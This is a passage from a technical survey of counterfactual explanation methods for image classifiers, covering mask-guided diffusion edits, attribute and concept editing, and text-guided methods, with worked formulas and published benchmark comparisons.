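- The narrower mask applies to the clean estimate that goes to the decision model. It keeps only a quarter or half of the wider mask's pixels, those with the largest gradients, and the rest of the estimate is the untouched query.

Guo and colleagues introduced the second mask because the decision model's gradient shrinks as the edit approaches the target class, which lets the terms that pull the image back towards the query dominate. A narrower mask probably helps because the clean estimate contains less of the edit, so the decision model takes longer to predict the target class and its gradient stays useful for longer.

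An ablation on CelebA's smile task supports the moving mask. FID was 15.9 with strong guidance and no mask, 4.2 with a fixed mask, and 0.71 with a mask recomputed at each step. Narrowing the second mask left FID unchanged but raised COUT from 0.81 to 0.87.

MaskDiME needs no new training if a diffusion model for the dataset already exists. On the same graphics card, it ran over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, and used about a tenth as much memory as ACE and RCSB. Its main weakness is the quality of the gradients, which Guo and colleagues found noisy and inconsistent on ImageNet, a dataset with many classes. This may explain part of RCSB's lead there.

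### Staying at one noise level

In MaskDiME the noise level falls throughout the edit, so early steps can make large changes but place them poorly, while late steps are precise but can change little. *FiRe*, from August 2026, describes a method that keeps the noise level constant. It mixes 60 per cent of the query image with 40 per cent noise, then adjusts this noisy image up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a network trained to predict the clean image in a single pass does so.

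FiRe also uses two masks, both based on the decision model's gradients. One covers every region selected so far, so that a half-finished change isn't lost when the gradients shift to another region. The other covers only the current region, with softened edges, and determines which changes appear in the final image.

The adjustments grow as the search goes on but shrink as the target probability p approaches the stopping threshold of 0.85. After the first round, the strength in round k, counted from 0 to 14, is

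strength = 0.02 · (k / 14) · (0.85 − p) / 0.85

In round 7, with p = 0.51, this gives 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004. FiRe stops as soon as p reaches 0.85, and more than 99 per cent of successful searches finish within ten rounds.

The ablation on CelebA-HQ smiles separates these ideas:

| Version | FID | MNAC | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling noise, no mask | 31.5 | 2.98 | 90.3 |
| Fixed noise, no mask | 19.1 | 2.95 | 95.2 |
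| Fixed noise, MaskDiME's masks | 9.4 | 1.75 | 93.7 |
| Fixed noise, FiRe's masks | 4.0 | 1.44 | 99.9 |
| Adaptive strength added | 3.5 | 1.42 | 99.9 |
| Early stopping added (FiRe) | 2.0 | 1.22 | 99.9 |

Fixed noise helps, but the masks help more. Early stopping also improves FID but slightly lowers COUT, from 0.66 to 0.62.

On CelebA's smile task, FiRe produced 1,000 explanations in 6.4 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME. But its clean-image network took 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors. Someone who already has a diffusion model for these portraits would save about 13 minutes per 1,000 explanations, so they would need to produce nearly 100,000 to make up for the training time. The comparison is fairer for a new dataset, because every method here except the user's choice of mask depends on a trained generator.

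### Editing a compressed version of the image

Editing a compressed image also saves time. An autoencoder like the one in Stable Diffusion turns a 256×256 picture into a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position, 48 times fewer values than the original. But decoding the grid changes details everywhere in the picture, even if the search has edited only one corner.

ECED, the method by Luu and colleagues, uses a heat map of the evidence for the original class to select a region, then sets the gradient to zero everywhere else. The masked gradient still points in a useful direction because its dot product with the full gradient is the sum of its squared entries, which is positive unless they are all zero. To preserve the background, ECED adjusts the decoder separately for each photograph, which uses up some of the time that compression saves.

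*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) avoids that adjustment by pasting the original pixels back after decoding. It uses flow matching, in which a network predicts a velocity that moves a noisy code towards a clean one. It starts from a mix of 60 per cent the query's code and 40 per cent noise, and takes 20 steps.

At each step the decision model supplies a second direction, the one that raises the probability of the target class. The two often conflict. CLEAR splits the decision model's direction into a part along the velocity and a part at right angles to it. If the first part points backwards, CLEAR weakens it by a fraction

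β = −cos(angle between the two directions) / 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Suppose the velocity is (1, 0) and the decision model's direction is (−0.2, 0.98). The cosine between them is −0.2, so β = 0.4. CLEAR keeps 60 per cent of the component that points against the velocity, which changes the direction to (−0.12, 0.98).

This correction is mild in practice, as CLEAR retains 83 to 89 per cent of the conflicting part across five tasks. For smiles, it still lowered the FID to 2.2, compared with 4.5 when all of the conflicting part was kept. Removing all of the conflicting part reduced the flip rate from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent.

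CLEAR chooses the region to edit by recomputing a Grad-CAM map of the target class at each step. It selects the top 5 per cent of pixels for smiles, 12 per cent for age and 30 per cent for ImageNet, then keeps only the largest connected patch. Keeping the first region throughout lowered the flip rate to 93.7 per cent. Skipping the final step, which pastes in original pixels, raised FID from 2.2 to 3.5. CLEAR needed no new training and ran 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME.

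### Results on portraits and streets

Most of these methods have scores for CelebA-HQ's smile task:

| Method | How it selects the region | FID | Split FID | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | no region | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.65 | 97.0 |
| ACE, absolute distance | largest pixel changes | 3.2 | 20.2 | 0.55 | at least 95 |
| RCSB | fixed beforehand | 3.0 | 20.0 | 0.83 | 98.9 |
| ECED | fixed beforehand | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.84 | – |
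| MaskDiME | gradients at each step | 2.5 | 18.1 | 0.69 | 99.4 |
| FiRe | gradients at each step | 2.0 | 17.9 | 0.62 | 99.9 |
| CLEAR | Grad-CAM at each step | 2.2 | 17.4 | 0.65 | 99.6 |

Confining the edit clearly helps, but the last three rows are too close to rank. FiRe has a better FID than CLEAR but a worse split FID, and CLEAR's published comparison doesn't include FiRe. One group at the Technical University of Denmark developed MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR, and took many of the older scores from earlier papers. The original ACE paper reports only that the method's flip rate is at least 95 per cent.

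The newest methods have no driving results. FiRe's experiments cover portraits and chest X-rays, and CLEAR's cover portraits and ImageNet. Guo and colleagues' driving comparison doesn't include RCSB either. For street scenes the evidence therefore comes mainly from DiME, ACE and MaskDiME. The BDD100K scores appeared earlier, and these are the scores for BDD-OIA:

| Method | FID | Split FID | SimSiam similarity | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
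|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 13.7 | 26.1 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 91.7 |
| ACE, absolute distance | 2.1 | 22.1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 99.9 |
| ACE, squared distance | 3.3 | 22.8 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 100.0 |
| MaskDiME | 5.4 | 23.4 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 100.0 |

As on BDD100K, ACE stays closer to the original photographs and MaskDiME has the higher COUT. In examples selected by Guo and colleagues, MaskDiME changed the colour of traffic lights more effectively than ACE. If that holds in general, MaskDiME's worse FID could be partly due to edits that people can see.

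FiRe and CLEAR may also need changes before they suit driving. Both keep only the largest connected patch of the saliency map. This works for a mouth, but in the street scene at the start, the traffic light was apart from the brake lights of the car ahead. Either method could only show one of them changing, and might fail if the decision depended on both. Grad-CAM is also coarse, since in a network like the DenseNet-121 that these driving papers explain, one cell of the final feature map covers 32×32 pixels, about five times the area of a 10×20-pixel traffic light.

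### Masks from gradients and masks with names

STEEX restricts edits by category, such as traffic lights or buildings, while MaskDiME and its successors use the decision model's gradients to choose where to edit. A gradient mask needs no labels and can select a region that nobody thought to check. With STEEX, Jacob and colleagues had to target buildings to isolate the effect of the coloured gleams, and a user who had allowed edits only to traffic lights would have missed that effect.

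A gradient mask doesn't identify the objects it covers. In a 512×256 street scene, the 10 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients number 13,107, about 65 times the area of a 200-pixel traffic light, and MaskDiME then widens the mask further. Even if the mask includes the light, it also includes many other things, and the viewer has to work out which of them mattered.

With a named region, a failed search is also informative. If no edit to the pedestrians flips the decision, that is some evidence that the decision doesn't depend on them, provided the generator can draw pedestrians properly. A moving mask can't provide this evidence, because the search shifts to other pixels until an edit flips the decision. Sobieski and colleagues used a named region on a photograph of a volcano and a seashore, which the classifier had labelled "volcano". They allowed only the seashore to change, and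 the label switched to "seashore" once the water became lighter and shapes like stones appeared.

Their experiments also allow a direct comparison of named, gradient-based and random regions. Each cell lists zebras and sorrels first, then cheetahs and cougars, then the two cat breeds:

| Region | FID | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential 10% of the image | 8.0 / 17.2 / 23.0 | 0.74 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 94.7 / 100 / 100 |
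| Most influential 30% | 13.0 / 30.2 / 41.1 | 0.70 / 0.79 / 0.82 | 99.7 / 100 / 100 |
| The animal, found by its name | 32.8 / 37.2 / 52.0 | 0.74 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 98.9 / 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Random shapes, 10–20% | 6.7 / 9.0 / 12.4 | 0.85 / 0.72 / 0.73 | 87.6 / 96.6 / 96.9 |
| Random shapes, 20–30% | 7.8 / 11.6 / 17.7 | 0.53 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 92.2 / 99.6 / 99.3 |

Sobieski and colleagues present the last two rows as evidence that RCSB can handle arbitrary regions drawn by users. But a flip is weak evidence that the region was the right one, since random shapes flip nearly as many decisions as regions chosen for their influence. Some of the random shapes must cover part of the animal, and a change in any of several places may be enough to flip the decision. In another example, editing either a cat's paws or its snout made the classifier output "tiger".

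FID is even less helpful, because the random shapes score best. Sobieski and colleagues explain that such shapes often miss the object, so RCSB leaves much of the region unchanged. A method can therefore improve its FID by misplacing the mask. Restoring the original pixels doesn't solve this either. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that leaving everything outside the mask untouched doesn't show that the mask separates the regions that matter from those that don't.

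A researcher could combine the two kinds of mask by using MaskDiME to select the pixels, then using the category labels that exist for 10,000 BDD100K images to count how much of each edit falls on traffic lights, vehicles, road or buildings. A large share on buildings would suggest that the model wrongly relies on them, and a second search limited to buildings could test this. The published scores for street scenes don't include such a count.

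Even a well-placed mask controls only where an edit happens. If the mask covers the car ahead, the car's colour, brake lights and apparent size can all change together, so the viewer can't tell which change flipped the decision. Concept-guided diffusion methods address this by restricting which property changes.

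## Changing attributes, concepts and object parts

Researchers have tried to isolate single properties by editing attributes (such as glasses), object parts (such as a beak) and lists of concepts (such as "child" or "bed"). These edits are easier to describe, but they rely on assumptions about what affects the decision model's output, and those assumptions can be wrong.

### Looking past the obvious change

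Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) introduced DiVE, the autoencoder method that later papers used as a baseline, in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. They pointed out that most methods explain a smile classifier by adding or removing a smile, which flips the decision but tells a developer little about the classifier's faults. They wanted edits that flip the decision without changing the smile, for example by changing the hair colour.

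DiVE trains a variational autoencoder with an objective that pushes each number in the latent code to control a separate property. It then looks for several changes to the query's code at once, minimising the sum of three terms:

- the decision loss of each edited image
- a distance term that adds up absolute differences, both in the pixels and in the code, so that few properties change
- a diversity term that grows when two changes point in similar directions

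The diversity term uses the squared cosine between each pair of changes, which is 0.5 for (1, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But a smile can depend on several numbers in the code, so even perpendicular changes may produce the same smile in different ways.

To avoid this, Rodríguez and colleagues measure how strongly each number influences the classifier with Fisher information. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives probability p, this equals p(1 − p) times the square of the number's effect on the log-odds. At p = 0.5, a number with an effect of 2 scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, and one with an effect of 0.4 scores 0.04. The most influential numbers usually control the obvious attribute. The best version of DiVE puts numbers that influence the classifier together into the same group and lets each explanation change only one group. One explanation may still alter the smile, but the others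 must change something else.

They counted an explanation as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's answer but not an oracle's. For a classifier of "young", 51.1 per cent of this version's edits were non-trivial, against 43.5 per cent for plain DiVE and 5.1 per cent for Progressive Exaggeration. Sorting the numbers by influence without grouping them gave 43.0 per cent, so it did not help here.

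Like the flip rate, this measure would give a perfect adversarial attack a perfect score, so it is more informative to test the method on a classifier with a known flaw. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated Singla and colleagues' test with a smile classifier trained on portraits in which only the men smiled. DiVE's edits changed the person's apparent gender in 22 per cent of cases when the target was "smiling" and 36 per cent when it was "not smiling". They estimated the classifier's actual bias at 75 and 67 per cent, respectively, so DiVE revealed the flaw but greatly understated it.

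### Finding attributes with the classifier's help

StylEx takes the opposite approach and looks for the most influential attributes. *Explaining in Style* (2021) builds it on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network whose individual internal numbers, called style coordinates, often each control one visible attribute. An ordinary StyleGAN2 may leave out details that matter to a particular classifier, so StylEx uses the classifier when training the generator.

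An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and the generator redraws the photograph from that code and the classifier's output. Training uses the usual losses for realism and similarity, and also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the photograph and the copy.

A procedure called AttFind then ranks the coordinates. It moves each one up and down in many images and measures the average effect on the classifier's score for the target class. After choosing the coordinate with the largest effect, it sets aside the images for which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the ranking on the rest. Here is an invented example with four images:

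| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.35 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

AttFind picks A first. If an effect above 1 counts as large, it then sets aside images 1 and 2, where A has a large effect. On the other two images, C averages 2.0 and B only 0.2, so AttFind picks C second. B has the second-largest average across all four images, but it adds little because it works on the same images as A.

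To explain one photograph, StylEx can show its most influential attributes separately, or add them one after another until the decision flips. The researchers measured how many of 1,000 images flipped with at most ten attributes, with and without the classifier in training:

| Classifier | Classifier left out of training (%) | StylEx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Perceived age | 93.0 | 93.9 |
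| Cats or dogs | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Eye disease in retinal scans | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The extra training makes almost no difference on faces, so testing on faces alone would not have shown its value. On retinal scans, the generator without this training produced only healthy eyes, so no search could have found the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping the classification of 94 per cent of those images required changing 40 attributes.

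The extra training means that each classifier needs its own generator. The loss also rewards anything that reproduces the classifier's output, so the generator could learn patterns people can't see. The evidence that this didn't happen is indirect but fairly good. After seeing animations of two attributes, people matched a further example to the right attribute in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. Everyone who described the top coordinate for perceived age used the word "glasses", and the top retinal attributes matched known signs of the disease.

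StylEx's coordinates have no names until a person looks at them and names them. This suits a search for unknown flaws, and *Explaining in Style* states that the aim is to explain what the classifier has learned, including its biases, rather than the true label.

### Borrowing parts from a real photograph

DiVE and StylEx can only show images that their generators can produce. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) needs no generator because it takes the replacement parts from a "distractor", a real photograph of the target class.

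They split the classifier into two stages. The first turns a photograph into a 7×7 grid, in which each cell holds 512 numbers that describe part of the picture. The second turns the grid into a decision. The method copies cells from the distractor's grid into the query's grid:

new grid = (1 − a) ∘ query grid + a ∘ P · distractor grid

Here a contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any cell can go in any position, and ∘ means cell-by-cell multiplication. With 49 cells in each grid, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps. The method tries them all, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the target class, and repeats until the decision flips.

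In one example, the classifier identified a bird as a crested auklet, and the best swap for moving the prediction towards "red-faced cormorant" replaced the beak. Another swap replaced a bird's head with the long legs of the bird in the distractor image, which is hard to read as an explanation. The two swapped cells showed the same body part in only 20 per cent of cases.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a reward for swapping like with like. A second network, trained without labels, estimates the probability s that a distractor cell shows the same part as the query cell. The method then picks the swap with the highest value of

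log(probability of the target class) + 0.4 · log(s)

The main example starts from a sacred kingfisher, which has a black beak, and the target is the red-beaked stork-billed kingfisher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the wing with the distractor's head gives a target probability of 0.5, with s = 0.001, and replacing the beak with the distractor's beak gives 0.3, with s = 0.2. The formula gives −0.69 − 2.76 = −3.46 for the first swap and −1.20 − 0.64 = −1.85 for the second. The beak swap therefore scores higher, although the wing-to-head swap gives a higher target probability.

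Vandenhende and colleagues also let the method choose cells from several distractors. They tested the parts of their method on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species:

| Version | Same part in both images (%) | Swaps until the flip | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Goyal and colleagues | 8.3 | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Part matching | 22.0 | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| Several distractors | 13.8 | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| Both | 36.0 | 3.8 | 10.82 |
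| Both, after discarding unlikely pairs | 35.3 | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The 27 per cent gain in semantic consistency reported in the paper's abstract is a rise of 27 percentage points, from 8.3 to 35.3 per cent, so the rate more than quadrupled. Almost two thirds of the swaps still don't pair the same part.

Part matching alone increased the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8. The swaps that most affect this classifier often don't make sense to people, and a readable explanation leaves some of them out. Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations remain faithful because the second network never alters the classifier's predictions. Each flip is faithful in that sense, but the second network influences which flip the user sees.

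Region exchange also produces no counterfactual image. The decision flips on a mixed feature grid that perhaps no real photograph would produce, and the composite images in the papers are only illustrations.

In the kingfisher example, the swapped region included both the beak and the forehead. To find out which property mattered, Vandenhende and colleagues compared the classifier's weights with those of separate detectors for attributes such as "red beak". The resulting explanation is that changing the beak from black to red matters most. For 74.5 per cent of the explanations, the top attribute was one that truly differs between the two species, compared with 67.0 per cent for the earlier method. These figures don't show whether the classifier relied on that attribute, because it could ignore a real difference between two species and use something else.

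Both teams also used the swaps to teach people to recognise birds. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, graduate students reached 78.8 per cent accuracy with the swaps as feedback, 74.3 per cent with heat maps and 71.1 per cent when told only that an answer was wrong. The difference between swaps and heat maps was far from statistically significant. Vandenhende and colleagues tested 25 crowd workers on 155 pairs of species, and accuracy was 80.5 per cent with part matching and 76.7 per cent with the earlier method.

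### Counting changes to a list of concepts

A list of the objects in a picture makes edits easier to describe and compare. *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) uses images that already have such lists and a hierarchy of concepts in which, for example, a cat is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Such structured collections of facts are called knowledge graphs.

An explanation consists of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the query's list into the list of another image, one that the classifier assigns to the target class. Replacing a concept costs as much as the number of steps between the two concepts in the hierarchy. Inserting or deleting one costs the number of steps to the top. In a small hierarchy with cats and dogs under "mammal", ants under "insect", and both groups under "animal", the costs are:

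| Edit | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace cat with mammal | cat – mammal | 1 |
| Replace cat with dog | cat – mammal – dog | 2 |
| Delete cat | cat – mammal – animal – top | 3 |
| Replace cat with ant | cat – mammal – animal – insect – ant | 4 |

If the query shows a cat and an ant, and another image shows a dog and an ant, pairing cat with dog and ant with ant has a total cost of 2, while pairing cat with ant and ant with dog has a total cost of 8. A matching algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest cost, and the method returns the target-class image with the lowest total. Users can also assign an infinite cost to impossible edits, such as making an old person young.

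The lists can include relations between objects. When Dervakos and colleagues compared pictures of pedestrians near parked bikes with pictures of riders, the most common insertion was "riding a wheeled vehicle". A list of objects alone would not have shown this difference, since both groups contain people and bikes.

In another example, a classifier of places labelled one image "bedroom" and another "playhouse", and the only edit needed to turn the first image's list into the second's was to insert a child. The second image also showed a bedroom, so its label was wrong, and the edit suggests that the child caused the mistake. But the method doesn't change any pixels, so Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether adding a child to the first photograph would flip its label. The two photographs also differ in light, camera angle and other things that their lists leave out.

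Their claim that the explanations are guaranteed to be valid therefore holds only in the sense that the other image has the target class. The listed edits may not be the reason it does, so such an explanation is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

Counting edits across many images gives better hypotheses. For a classifier that detects COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, changing the person's sex was among the most common edits. Dervakos and colleagues then checked the training data and found that 42 per cent of the women had tested positive, compared with 27 per cent of the men.

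### Carrying out the edits one at a time

Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, connected these lists to an image editor, so that the classifier can judge the edited photograph. Their method trains nothing and only needs the classifier's answers. It has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest list of edits from the query to an image of the target class.
2. Choose one edit, such as "remove the car", and mark the area to change.
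3. Let Stable Diffusion repaint that area.
4. Show the result to the classifier, and return to step 2 if the decision hasn't flipped.

A vision-language model can choose the order of edits based on the image, or the method can start with those that most often separate the two classes.

Spanos and colleagues write that applying the whole list of edits guarantees the target class, because it leads to an existing image of that class. But the repainted photograph matches that image only in its list of objects. On BDD100K, a DenseNet classifier changed its prediction in only 85 to 89 per cent of cases, even though the method could use every edit on the list.

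They also showed volunteers each sequence of edits and asked at which step the decision should change. These are the average numbers of edits in that study:

| Decision model | Edits until the model flipped | Edits until people expected a flip |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| EfficientNet | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 1.3 |

In one street scene, people expected the prediction to change from "stop" to "move" once the car blocking the way was gone. The prediction of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model from Anthropic, changed at that point. DenseNet's changed only after six edits, by which point a pavement and a building had been removed and a halo added.

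Spanos and colleagues suggest that conventional classifiers don't use concepts as people do. In STEEX's example, the green light also outweighed a stopped car, so DenseNet may well have ignored the missing car. But the result has other possible explanations. The lists come from object annotations, so an edit can remove a car or a traffic light but can't switch off a brake light or turn a traffic light from red to green. Earlier methods suggest that driving classifiers respond strongly to these changes. If DenseNet relies on them, the editor will keep removing objects until something flips the decision, and that may be a visible error in the picture.

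The comparison also favours Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that model was used to help decide where to insert objects and what to paint in place of removed ones. Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that the group of volunteers was small.

Testing edits one at a time shortens explanations. On Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations, the full list of differences between two images contained about 12 edits on average. A ResNet classifier changed its prediction after about 2.5 edits, so most of the list was unnecessary.

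### A concept layer inside the diffusion model

Inserting and deleting whole objects is too coarse for faces, where the interesting change may be a smile. C-VCE, which Oueslati and colleagues published in July 2026, builds concepts such as "smiling" or "young" into a diffusion model. A layer in the middle of the denoising network predicts the probability of each concept. The rest of the network uses these values to generate the image, so a user can change "smiling" from 0 to 1 and let the network continue.

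During training, the network learns to remove noise and to predict the concept labels of the dataset at the same time. To strengthen an edit, C-VCE compares two noise predictions, one with the user's concepts and one with the concepts the network inferred itself:

noise = (1 + w) · (prediction with the user's concepts) − w · (prediction with the inferred concepts)

Oueslati and colleagues set w = 3, so predictions of 0.20 and 0.10 for one value combine to 4 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.50. This equals the second prediction plus four times the difference between the two, which makes the smile more pronounced. C-VCE limits the edit with a gradient mask and steers the picture back to the query outside the mask.

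On CelebA's smile task, they compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a diffusion method that takes its direction from a separate classifier's gradients:

| Method | Average pixel change | Flip rate (%) | Same person (%) | No face detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-DVCE | 0.0227 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 3.8 |
| C-VCE | 0.0156 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 2.4 |

C-VCE makes smaller edits and ruins fewer faces than L-DVCE, which sometimes produces glowing teeth. But it is less clear what C-VCE explains. A concept layer trained on the dataset's labels sets the direction of the edit, and a separate classifier is used afterwards to count the flips. A flip shows that this classifier responds to a typical smile, but not that a smile is the feature it relies on most, because the user chose the smile in advance.

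Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces with both methods, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the beard classifier's prediction in 74.8 per cent of cases, while C-VCE did so in 1.3 per cent because it mostly left the faces unchanged. They present this as respect for the data and, in their discussion of future work, call it "semantic refusal".

This keeps the pictures plausible, but a developer may need to know how a classifier handles rare combinations. C-VCE left the faces unchanged because the generator did not draw the beard, so the images don't show how the classifier would respond to one. A user who saw only these images might mistake them for evidence that a beard has no effect on the classifier's decisions about women.

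The evidence covers only faces, and Oueslati and colleagues list slow generation and a fixed editing strength as further limitations. Using C-VCE on street scenes would first require a list of concepts and labels for each.

### Steering edits away from spurious features

C-VCE suppresses rare combinations as a side effect of learning from the data. CECAS, which Qiao and colleagues published in July 2025, deliberately steers edits away from spurious features. In one of their motivating examples, ACE's edits from "young" to "old" put dark patches on some women's chins. They attribute the patches to the correlation between beards and age among men in the dataset.

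CECAS assumes that an image arises from causal factors, which determine its true label, and spurious factors, which do not. A variational autoencoder tries to separate the two within the decision model's internal features. A small auxiliary classifier g then learns to predict the label from the spurious part s alone. The search is ACE's attack through a diffusion filter F, with an added penalty:

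minimise over x′: decision loss(M(F(x′)), y) + α · cross-entropy(g(s), g(s′))

Here s′ is the spurious part of the edited image. Suppose that g gives "old" a probability of 0.3 for the original face. If an edit doesn't change the spurious features, the cross-entropy is 0.61. If it adds a feature such as a beard and g's probability rises to 0.8, the cross-entropy is 1.19. With α = 0.5, the weight used for age on CelebA, that increase adds 0.29 to the loss. A second stage builds a mask and restores the original pixels outside it, much as ACE does.

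Qiao and colleagues separate spurious factors from causal ones by assuming that the two are independent, which is doubtful. If the causal factors alone determine the label, factors independent of them can't help predict it, and g would have nothing to learn. A feature like a beard is a problem because it correlates with age in the training data. The autoencoder relies on the independence assumption alone to identify spurious features, and Qiao and colleagues don't report checking the results against features that people had labelled as spurious.

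The results are good on most of the usual scores. On CelebA-HQ's age task, CECAS flipped 96.2 per cent of decisions and had an FID of 5.6, while ACE flipped 63.5 per cent and had an FID of 9.7. The correlation difference, their measure of unintended changes, is more relevant to the method's purpose, and there the results are mixed (lower is better):

| Task | DiME | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|
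| CelebA, smile | 1.99 | 2.05 | 2.29 |
| CelebA, gender | 4.91 | 5.44 | 4.53 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 2.52 | 2.76 | 2.42 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 4.00 | 5.73 | 5.33 |
| CelebA-HQ, gender | 7.55 | 9.66 | 8.30 |

On the driving scenes of BDD-OIA, ACE had a better FID (9.5 against 15.3) and LPIPS (0.032 against 0.045), while CECAS had a slightly better COUT (0.77 against 0.73). Both flipped more than 99 per cent of decisions. The penalty weight α was only 0.005 on this dataset, a hundredth of its value for age on CelebA, so the penalty may have had little effect.

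### When the classifier does rely on a spurious feature

Qiao and colleagues concede that the decision model may use spurious features, but they leave these features unchanged because edits to them often aren't meaningful or actionable and can introduce artefacts that make the image less realistic. They illustrate the first reason with a traffic sign, whose shape they consider spurious and whose content they consider causal. The example is debatable, since a stop sign has its own shape so that drivers can recognise it.

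The first reason applies to someone who wants advice. If a loan applicant asks what to change, an answer about an irrelevant feature is useless or even insulting. But a developer looking for flaws needs to see the irrelevant feature. If an age classifier treats a dark chin as a sign of age, ACE's patches on women's faces are the most valuable part of the explanation, and CECAS is designed to remove them.

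Qiao and colleagues' own parameter study suggests this matters. As they raised α on CelebA's smile task, both the flip rate and COUT fell steadily. They conclude that many flips at low α came from "spurious shortcuts". If so, the classifier relies on such shortcuts, and the edits at high α misrepresent how it usually decides. The evidence isn't conclusive, because almost any extra penalty makes flips harder. But they can't use the fall as evidence of shortcuts and also describe the edits at high α as a better account of the classifier's decisions.

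The gender-biased smile classifier would be a good test of CECAS. Its decisions depend heavily on gender, and DiVE's edits revealed part of that dependence. If CECAS's penalty worked perfectly, CECAS's edits would change only the smile, and the classifier would look sound. Qiao and colleagues didn't test a classifier with a planted flaw.

CECAS could still help find flaws if a developer ran it twice, with and without the penalty. A decision that flips easily without the penalty but hardly at all with it may depend on a spurious feature, and the image edited without the penalty would show which one. The developer could then copy only that feature, such as the dark patch on the chin, into other photographs and see whether the decision changes.

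## Using language to steer edits and to summarise them

Copying a suspected feature into other photographs is a good way to test a classifier, but someone has to name the feature first. A fixed list of concepts includes only those someone thought of in advance. Models that connect images with free text can make an edit from almost any phrase and can also describe what an edit changed.

### A learned word for each class

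*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* introduces TIME, a method from the same team as DiME and ACE. Unlike those methods, TIME requires only the decision model's outputs, not its gradients. It generates images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.

Stable Diffusion turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A technique called textual inversion adds an invented word to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, until prompts with that word produce a particular object or style. TIME uses it as follows:

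1. Learn a context word from all the training images, using the prompt "A CONTEXT picture". The word captures what the images have in common, such as a centred face.
2. Sort the training images by the decision model's predictions, and learn one word for each class from the images in it. The prompt is now "A CONTEXT image with a CLASS".
3. Run the diffusion process backwards on the query image, using the word for its current class. This gives a noisy image from which the generator can recover the query almost exactly.
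4. Remove the noise again, using the word for the target class.

Exchanging the words often changed too little. In the last two steps, TIME therefore pushes the image away from one class as well as towards the other. When it removes the noise, it combines two predictions in the same way as C-VCE:

noise = (1 + w) · (prediction with the target word) − w · (prediction with the current word)

In a test on 1,000 portraits, this flipped 92.9 per cent of smile decisions, against 75.9 per cent for the usual version, which subtracts a prediction made with an empty prompt. Leaving out the context word lowered the rate to 73.9 per cent. If an edit fails, TIME adds more noise or raises w and tries again. Going from 25 to 35 of the 50 noise steps raised the flip rate from 41.0 to 92.9 per cent but lowered face similarity from 0.86 to 0.67.

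These are the scores on CelebA-HQ, with the smile classifier first and the age classifier second:

| Method | FID | Split FID | Same person (%) | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 / 18.7 | 27.7 / 27.8 | 96.7 / 95.0 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 97.0 / 97.0 |
| ACE, absolute distance | 3.2 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 21.7 | 100 / 99.6 | 0.55 / 0.40 | at least 95 |
| TIME | 11.0 / 20.9 | 23.8 / 32.9 | 96.6 / 79.3 | 0.63 / 0.31 | 97.1 / 89.9 |

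TIME does well on smiles but clearly worse on age, where a fifth of the edited faces no longer pass as the same person. It takes 45 seconds per explanation, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME. Learning the words takes hours, rather than the days needed to train a new generator. TIME also works on models whose owners share only the predictions. Jeanneret and colleagues give the example of medical data, where access to gradients could leak private information.

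### What the gradients would have shown

A classifier's gradient shows which changes to a particular image would raise the probability of the target class. TIME's class words instead capture what the images in one predicted class have in common, including features that are only correlated with the class. If most people a classifier labels "old" have grey hair, editing with the word for "old" will tend to add grey hair, even if the classifier ignores hair.

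Two classifiers that agree on most images would also get nearly the same words, even if they rely on different features. The three "young" classifiers from the STEEX experiments had each learned from a different part of the face, but they were 83 to 87 per cent accurate, so they must have sorted most portraits the same way. They would therefore be a hard test for TIME.

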